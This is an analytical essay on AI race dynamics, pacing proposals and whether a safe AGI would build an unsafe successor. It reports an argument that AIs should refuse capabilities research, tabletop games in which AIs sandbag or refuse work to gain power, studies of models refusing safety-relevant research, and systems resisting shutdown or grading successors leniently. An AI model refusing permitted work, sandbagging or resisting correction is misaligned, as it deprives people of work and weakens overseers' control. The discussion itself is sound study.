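There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* = 0, teams don't mind who succeeds, and if *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

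Take the case in which no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than watching a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

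*s* = μ / (*en*).

In this model of a race between *n* teams, μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, and *e* measures the enmity between teams. If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if μ = 1 | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 |
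|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 60% |

In this model, every team wants to avoid a disaster, knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, and is free to be as safe as it likes, so the premises of will, knowledge and freedom all hold. With five bitter rivals, the chance of disaster can still be 80%. LeCun's "you just don't build it" fails here because a team that refuses to cut corners mostly leaves the decision to one that will.

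Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, information about teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everything. A team that sees a rival close behind knows that skimping on safety could decide the race. Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, but complete ignorance is always safest.

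This is in tension with sharing evidence, the remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Developers could in principle tell one another what is dangerous without revealing who is ahead, but the same test report often reveals both, as when a company announces that its model has become dangerously good at hacking.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest remedies that include building trust, merging teams and steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little. The last remedy applies to the choice of design. It would favour a design that needs its safety features in order to work, because a team could not get ahead by leaving them out.

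Teams in the model can't drop out, though, and some people think a well-informed team would want to. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which everyone loses as soon as anyone finishes. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that a race to AGI between the United States and China would be a suicide race, because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. The formula partly supports his argument. The extra value of winning is *se*, so a team that expected its own AI to be a disaster would gain nothing by hurrying. Teams race because they think they will keep control. Tegmark says much the same about his opponents, who accept that AI could take over but predict that theirs won't.

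### Races that do less harm

Later models suggest that competition is not always so destructive. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study when rival states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

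A calculation much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, and that the harm to it is *e* if it loses and 1 if there is a disaster. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing anyway. Its expected harm is then 0.1 + 0.7*e*, which is less than *e* only if *e* is above one third. If a weaker laggard has only a 5% chance of winning and the same 10% chance of causing a disaster, it should deploy only if *e* is above two thirds.

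Stafford and colleagues find that when hostility is high, a fairly capable laggard cuts corners on safety, and that the shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. An even race can therefore be safer than one in which a competitor is slightly behind.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. In the calculation above, a laggard with *e* = 0.3 waits, because its expected loss is 0.31 if it deploys and 0.3 if it waits. If safety research halves the chance of disaster to 5%, and the laggard loses in the other 75% of cases, its expected loss from deploying falls to 0.275, so it deploys. The risk from this laggard rises from zero to 5%. A partial fix may only make people willing to use a design they had avoided, although past a certain point further research does reduce the risk.

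There is some experimental support for the idea that developers take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who had fallen behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game, in which a safe move advances a player by 1 step, an unsafe move advances them by 1.5, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, a player who always chooses the unsafe move advances 13.5 steps instead of 9, but builds up a risk of losing everything. Only the player who takes the risk bears it, so the game is a better model of a company risking its own ruin than of one risking a global catastrophe. Volunteers also have much less at stake than a chief executive does.

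Self-interest might even favour stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race or observe a moratorium, and sets a racing country's safety level at 85%. Suppose this means that racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe, whoever wins. Suppose also that the countries are equally advanced, and that if only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, each country does better to keep to the moratorium as long as the other does, unless coming second safely is worth less than about 0.45 to it.

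All of these results depend heavily on *e*, which measures how bad it is to come second. For an AI company, commercial defeat is clearly better than a catastrophe, and the leading companies have all found customers while overtaking one another every few months, which suggests a fairly low *e*. But an executive who thinks a rival is reckless will see the rival's victory as a probable disaster, which pushes *e* towards 1. Mistrust about safety can then drive the race as strongly as greed, because executives who sincerely care about the world have a reason to hurry.

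### Does safety sell?

The models so far assume that a developer has to give something up to make a system safer. Many engineers would object that a product that fails is a bad product. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, making this point at the White House in September 2026: "Safety is how trust is earned." A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 model, expected teams to make their systems safe in at least some respects, because a system has to work in the real world.

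If they are right, choosing the safer design can speed development up rather than slow it down. A safe line that progresses a quarter faster than its unsafe rival, because its systems work better and earn more money, has a 56% chance of reaching AGI first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the danger seriously but also accepts that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

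The evidence from current models fits this fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest models, and their models also cheat least in Gray Swan's tests. That may be partly because these companies have more money to spend on the problem, but customers also have an obvious reason to prefer a coding agent that does the work over one that pretends to have done it.

The argument works for faults that the customer notices and pays for. Suppose an agent ruins one job in 50, costing the customer $200 each time. A firm that gives it 1,000 jobs a month loses $4,000 a month and will pay for a better agent. Now suppose another fault has a one-in-a-million chance per job of causing $1 billion of damage to other people. That averages $1,000 of damage per job, 250 times as much as the first fault causes. But the firm would use the agent for 83 years, on average, before this happened once. The figures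 are invented, but they show how customers can pay a developer to fix the smaller problem but not the larger one.

Bengio's main reply to people who ask why a corporation would not design only safe AI is that safety and profit sometimes diverge. His examples are fossil-fuel companies and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide's makers had strong reasons to avoid a ruinous scandal, but they sold the drug in dozens of countries before anyone established the harm. It never reached the American market because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence.

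Liability could make a developer pay for some of the hidden damage. If courts made companies pay for all the harm their agents did, an insurer would care about the one-in-a-million fault even if no customer did. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after the worst outcomes. Liability therefore works best for serious damage that a company can still afford to compensate.

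Customers may even like a product's fault. OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users rated flattering answers highly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the larger example of recommendation algorithms and addictive content, which spread widely in a market with healthy competition. No company in that market could win many users by making its product less absorbing than its rivals' products.

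Fixing visible faults could also reduce hidden ones, because the two may often have the same cause. In MacDiarmid's experiment at Anthropic, preventing the cheating also reduced the wider misalignment, so a company that fixes cheating for commercial reasons may get some protection against worse behaviour without extra effort. But a company that works on the problem only until customers stop complaining could easily choose a remedy like ordinary human feedback, which in that experiment mostly improved the model's behaviour in conversation.

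Few customers are likely to choose a model because its maker can read its reasoning, since that protects them only if something else has gone wrong. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to make Astra more efficient, but little commercial reason to keep its reasoning as easy to monitor as before. Commercial pressure makes AI more reliable at work that somebody checks, but the worry about AGI is mostly about what it would do when nobody could check, or when checking came too late.

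### Slowing down together

Companies could try to escape the race by agreeing to slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three laboratories to estimate how much this could achieve. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI systems more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, so each bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

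In the model, the three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field if they race, and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model uses them to compare policies. If the laboratories kept racing but each had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. If only one laboratory slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the other two would slow only part of the way to it.

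Gan's result gives some support to Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would achieve little. The result also depends on safety research continuing during a delay, so that people know more when they reach each dangerous stage. If they learned nothing from that research, going slowly could expose them to dangerous systems for longer.

The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Open Magazine's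 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

Many people in the industry want more than this. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

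The race model predicts that competitors will ask somebody to slow them all down, because each would be safer if everyone took more care and none can bring that about alone. A company can also support a rule for everyone and keep racing until the rule exists. The September call is therefore better evidence that the companies feel trapped than that they would accept a particular limit once they saw the details.

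Amodei gave some details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess their risks, admit outside testers and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

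David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape their own regulations to suit themselves. Basu reports that Sacks had treated the September accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei had called it only "a start".

Sacks has a point, whatever Amodei's motives are. A compulsory wait that applies to everyone helps the leader keep its lead, and the cost of assessments falls hardest on small organisations. If compliance cost $20 million, Anthropic would hardly notice, but Bengio's LawZero would have to spend two thirds of the money it started with. A law that covered only the companies training the largest models would spare LawZero, but it would also miss a small group that had discovered a brain-like algorithm. A rule can serve the companies that asked for it and still make the world safer, so the charge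 of capture doesn't settle whether the rule is good, but it is a reason to look closely at who is exempt.

No American law would bind Chinese developers. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A single member can block an agreement that needs everyone's consent, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues also describe. If each of 20 governments had an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be 64%. Negotiators usually respond by weakening the text until nobody objects.

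### Rules about pace and rules about design

Slowing AI development does not necessarily make the safer design more likely to arrive first. In the first-arrival model, halving the speed of both lines leaves the safe line's chance of arriving first at 50%, while halving the speed of the unsafe line alone raises it to 67%. If language models are the safer line, as Nesov thought, a rule that slows only the largest language models would cut their chance of arriving first to 33%.

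Pacing can still improve the odds indirectly, by giving people time to make an unsafe design safe or to start another safe line. With two safe lines and one unsafe line, all moving at the same speed, the chance that a safe line finishes first is again 67%. But this only helps if someone uses the time that way, which a pacing rule doesn't require.

A few proposals would act on the design itself. Tegmark wants each country to set safety standards for AI as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers could sell any AI tool that met them, but nobody could deploy AGI until its developer had shown quantitatively that people could control it. The standards would also cover the development of the most dangerous systems. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses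 a bargain in which the trailing rival gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping such a bargain than by breaking it, so nobody has to enforce it.

| Proposal | Would it slow development? | Would it affect which design wins? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Yes, if governments build and use the tools it asks for | Not directly |
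| White House accord | No | Only if an audit persuades a company to change course |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes | No |
| Amodei's power to block training | In some cases | Yes, if officials can refuse a run because of its design |
| Manchester Compact | No limit announced | Only if "human control" becomes a binding test that some designs fail |
| Tegmark's standards | Yes, for AGI | Yes |
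| Stafford and Trager's bargain | For one technology | Yes, if the rivals can agree on which design to give up |

Most of the proposals with political support in late 2026 would govern pace, disclosure or testing, partly because governments find such rules easier to write. An official can count days or inspect a data centre's electricity use without knowing how a model works, but has to be able to recognise an unsafe design in order to ban it.

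Tegmark cites limits of about one failure in a million hours for jet engines and one meltdown in a million years for reactors. Engineers can estimate rates this low because they can test the parts and calculate how failures combine. Showing by direct testing that an AI system fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure, and would work only if the system couldn't recognise the tests. A law that made developers compete on safety would therefore require tests that careful developers don't have.

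## Would a safe AGI refuse to build an unsafe successor?

A law that determined which AGI a company may build would still leave open what that AGI builds later. The danger from those later systems is called transitive risk. The selection claim addresses this risk with the assumption that a safe AGI would not create an unsafe successor.

The optimistic argument is that a safe AGI would refuse if its developer asked it to design a more capable system that was unsafe. The AGI would care how things turn out, so it wouldn't want a catastrophe. It would know at least as much about AI as its developer does, so it would notice any danger that a person would. And because it would be doing the work, it could decline.

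Each of these steps requires more than safety. An AGI could be safe, in the sense used here, simply because it is docile or has no interest in anything beyond its current task. Such an AGI would have no reason to refuse a dangerous job.

Knowing as much as people do would not be enough for an AGI to tell whether its successor would be safe, because people can't yet predict from a design how the finished system will behave. An AGI would have some advantages, such as being able to run a million experiments. But it would be judging a system more capable than itself, just as its developers were when they judged it.

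If Nesov is right that language models are plausibly safe because they imitate people, their safety comes from how developers train them, so a successor that used a different learning algorithm would not inherit it.

### Whether AGIs could hold back research

Nesov doubted that the first AGIs would be better placed than people to delay AI research until it was safe, though he thought their speed might help. AGIs that worked ten times as fast as people could do ten years of safety research in one year, but AGIs working on capabilities would speed up just as much. Safety research would catch up with capabilities only if somebody assigned more of the AGIs to it.

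He made an exception for AGIs that set up reliable governance of the risk. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a widely discussed online essay, considers how hard that would be. It assumes that developers have learned to make AGI follow orders and that progress is fairly gradual. The first AGI would then be too weak to stop every other project cleanly. It would have to break into rivals' computers and monitor the world for new projects. This could fail or start a nuclear war, so its owners might not dare to try.

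If nobody stops the spread of self-improving AGI, more and more people will have one. Any of these people could order their AGI to hide, grow stronger and attack first. The essay warns that the worst people might give this order soonest, because decent people would hesitate.

One commenter found a tension in this, arguing that an AGI that can win by attacking first can also stop its rivals, which makes governance by force feasible, while one that can't stop its rivals won't secure a lasting victory by attacking first. The author answered that a successful act could still be very bloody and that the wrong person might carry it out.

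The author hopes that world leaders, after talking to a superhuman AGI, will agree on a moratorium, share the benefits widely, and use AGIs to enforce the agreement. Countries have survived with nuclear weapons in a somewhat similar way, although only nine have them. The AGIs would help persuade governments and inspect compliance, but governments would still have to want the agreement.

### Obedience or judgement

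An AGI that follows its developer's instructions will build an unsafe successor if told to. People therefore still make the choice, and weak tests, past investment and close rivals make it hard for them. The same essay predicts that the first AGIs will follow instructions in this way, partly because the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. It also argues that instruction-following is probably easier to achieve than good values.

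Obedience has a safety advantage because it lets people correct mistakes. If an obedient AGI has a slight fault, its developers can tell it to help find the fault and accept the repair.

Alternatively, an AGI could refuse on its own judgement. Manheim recommends this in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, which he addresses partly to future AI systems, "just in case" they listen to reason when people will not. He argues that they would gain little by helping, because each model would be building its own replacement, and its company would try to give that replacement goals that suit the company. He adds that the companies that move fastest will take the least care. He therefore thinks an AI that can choose its research should refuse anything that isn't overwhelmingly about safety.

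But people may find it hard to control a system that can refuse them, or to tell whether its reasons are good. In the comments on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, several people recalled tabletop exercises in which players act out the arrival of AGI. In one game, the AGI was secretly well-intentioned, and whenever the Western players tried to get more out of it, it announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The other players were horrified because they took this as a sign of misalignment.

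In another game, an American AI refused to work on capabilities until the AI companies put people it trusted in power, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The refusal slowed research, as Manheim would want, but it also gave the AI a say in who ran the companies. People played the AIs in these games, so the games are poor evidence of what a real AI would do. They do show that a refusal for good reasons and a bid for power can look alike to observers.

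Refusal is also a problem if the system's values are slightly wrong. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argued that people may be unable to revise a very powerful system's values, even if those values have unforeseen effects. For example, hardly anyone expected the Industrial Revolution to change the climate.

### Objecting without resisting

An AGI could refuse without fighting back. It would say openly why it thought a project was dangerous, decline to work on it, and let its developers retrain it or switch it off, much like a conscientious objector who refuses to fight but doesn't resist arrest.

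Such a system would slow the developer down and put a warning on record. People could still correct it if it were mistaken, but they could also override its refusal when it was right. Manheim admits that a company could punish refusal or keep trying new versions until one complied. If each version independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of ten complies is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

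A commenter on his proposal doubted that a company would listen if its automated researcher told it to pause. The best arguments for pausing might be hard for people to follow, the staff would have strong motives to continue, and managers would press them to train the objections away. Another commenter noted that a developer could use safety techniques to do this, since methods that stop an untrustworthy model from deliberately doing poor work would also work on a trustworthy model that had good reasons to hold back.

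An AGI's objection would therefore matter more if someone other than the developer heard it. For example, a regulator could require companies to report a model's refusals to outside evaluators and to get permission before training the refusals away. People would still have to make and enforce the rule, but the AGI would give them information they might not otherwise have.

Another compromise is to give the AGI firm values of its own but keep the off switch. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* proposes an "artificial conscience" based on that of a good and wise person, and hopes the AGI would accept being shut down even if nobody could change its values. Training that combination may be hard, because a system that cares strongly about preventing a catastrophe has a reason to stay on whenever it thinks it is needed, much as Russell's robot did until it had fetched the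 coffee.

### The same race, with AIs in it

People are not holding back, which undercuts Signer's supposition that AGIs would hold back for the same reason people did. One reply to Manheim is that AIs would face the same dynamics. An AI might reason that if it refused to build its successor, another company's AI would build one anyway. Training would also favour beliefs that make an AI productive at research, such as the belief that current safety methods will probably work on the next model. An AI could therefore build an unsafe successor even if it sincerely wanted to avoid doing so.

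The commercial pressure is already strong. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. The company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A Claude model that refused to do capabilities research would be refusing to carry out that plan.

AIs might do better than people. People race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is. One commenter argued that this uncertainty should shrink as AIs learn to think more clearly, and shrink most for the AIs best able to speed up research or coordinate a halt. Human ability stays about the same, so people settle contested questions more slowly. The argument is plausible if training rewards accurate beliefs about risk, but much less so if it rewards convenient ones.

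Refusal may also be the wrong policy for a capable AI. If making AGI safe is only slightly too hard for people, a machine slightly smarter than people might solve the problem and build a safe successor. Manheim readily accepted this case, writing that his argument would have succeeded if the company had told the machine to do capabilities research and it had solved the safety problem instead.

A related objection is that an AGI could improve itself instead of building a successor with an unfamiliar design. It would have a copy of its own program and of the process that trained it, which already produces systems with values like its own. It could start with a mild change, such as choosing better training material for itself. This would be slower than searching for the most capable design, but the commenter who raised the objection guessed that a lead of a few months would make up for the delay.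 In that case, the AGI's values might survive many improvements, though small changes in them could still add up.

### What models do when asked

Two studies from 2026 tested how models respond to requests for help with AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) looked for signs that models would sabotage the research. An AI judge flagged a small share of the runs, but people read the flagged runs and found that every one was a false alarm. In most of them, the model had made a less than ideal choice but had given a reasonable justification for it.

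The institute found that two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused safety-relevant research tasks. Whether they refused a task depended largely on whether the research was relevant to safety or more general. An AI that behaved this way throughout a company would hold back the research meant to make its successors safe.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked five models to help with experiments on other AI systems, some of which raised questions about those systems' welfare. In a group of requests called the Distress Rig, Claude refused 15–17% of the time when the user gave no purpose or said that the work might inform research. When the user said the work was not for research, Claude refused 51% of the time. The refusal rate of Kimi, a Chinese model, rose from 13–18% to 55%.

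Claude's concern for other AIs shows that a model can have scruples about how people treat the next system. But the refusal rate depended heavily on one sentence about the user's purpose, which a model usually can't check. A developer that wanted help with a dangerous successor could describe the work as safety research, and might believe it. In the two cases where the paper judged that a refusal would do the most harm to safety research, Kimi refused less than 1% of the time and the other four models never did.

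The paper also warns that fully compliant models, which would train other models however anyone asks, could have similarly bad consequences. It leaves open how obedient people should want models to be.

Neither study tested whether a model would refuse to build something it had judged likely to cause a catastrophe. Models might refuse more firmly in that case, but they already help build their successors every day in ordinary work.

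### How much of the research AI already does

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

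The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the calculation includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies do give it access to their models.

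The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from larger training runs. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. To raise the total from two units to four without faster growth in training runs, better methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

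Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates a range of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a gain of about twelve times. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, but the staff's estimate is close to Cotra's.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in its stock-market filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that to meet the threshold the pace of progress must double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones, and Anthropic based its decision on expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models it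 meant or how large a speed-up it expected.

Expectations are worth counting because benchmarks measure a model only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would decide too late. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had already once noticed an acceleration only after it happened. In August it had estimated its speed-up at a factor of less than two. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July carried little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted report implied a speed-up of 1.97.

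On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. An executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than METR's measurements, but it supports the same conclusion.

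People at both companies still choose the designs. AI's growing share of the work makes it more urgent to know whether a successor would inherit its builder's safety, but it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. It plans to record critical development activity and use AI to watch for worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would also give people more time to look for such behaviour.

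### Ten generations

Suppose each generation of AGI has a 95% chance of producing a safe successor, and these chances are independent. The chance that ten generations in a row are safe is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With AI speeding up the research, ten generations might not take long.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal, and so does the assumption that the risk stays the same:

| Risk that a generation is unsafe | Chance that all ten are safe |
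|---|---:|
| 5% each time | 60% |
| 5% at first, rising by one point each time because the systems are harder to check | 37% |
| 5% at first, halving each time because each AGI does better safety research | 90% |
| 5% each time, but checks catch and repair four faults in five before anyone relies on the system | 90% |
| A single 5% risk, because all ten use the same method and it either works or fails for all of them | 95% |

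Optimists have good reasons to expect something like the third or fourth row. A safe AGI that cared about its successor would help test it and could compare it with older versions that people already trust. Developers could discard a bad successor and try again, so that an error in one generation would not pass to the next.

Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, is less sure that correction will keep working. In June 2026 he said he expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, in roughly two to three years. He argues that people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and fix its mistakes while the model is below human level, but that as models pass that level, they will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors.

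That could go wrong if, for example, a model that rates its successor's programs scores code slightly too highly when it passes every test but has a hidden flaw. The successor would learn to write such code and then rate the next model's work, perhaps even more leniently. Scores would rise with each generation, so people who could no longer judge the code themselves would see only improvement.

Companies hope that good character trained into a model will carry over as the model grows more capable. Irving recalls that he and Amodei already disagreed about this around 2018, when both were at OpenAI. He has since seen good behavior fail to carry over on a small scale. In about 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When the researchers also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems, which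 they noticed because they could read them.

Irving thinks that the companies' mix of character training, AI supervision and close monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He suggests, among other things, setting capable AIs against each other. An AI reviewer might expose a fault in a successor that people would miss. Similarly, when Lyndon Johnson led the US Senate, he could win a vote by calling it when enough of his opponents had left the room, but a rival as skilled as Johnson could have exposed the trick and got the rule changed.

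Review by a second model would work best if that model did not share the first one's fault. Two models with the same training data and the same kind of feedback may well miss the same problems, in which case the second adds little. A company could reduce this risk by using a reviewer from another line of research, or an older model from before AI feedback became common, though an older model might not be capable enough to follow the work.
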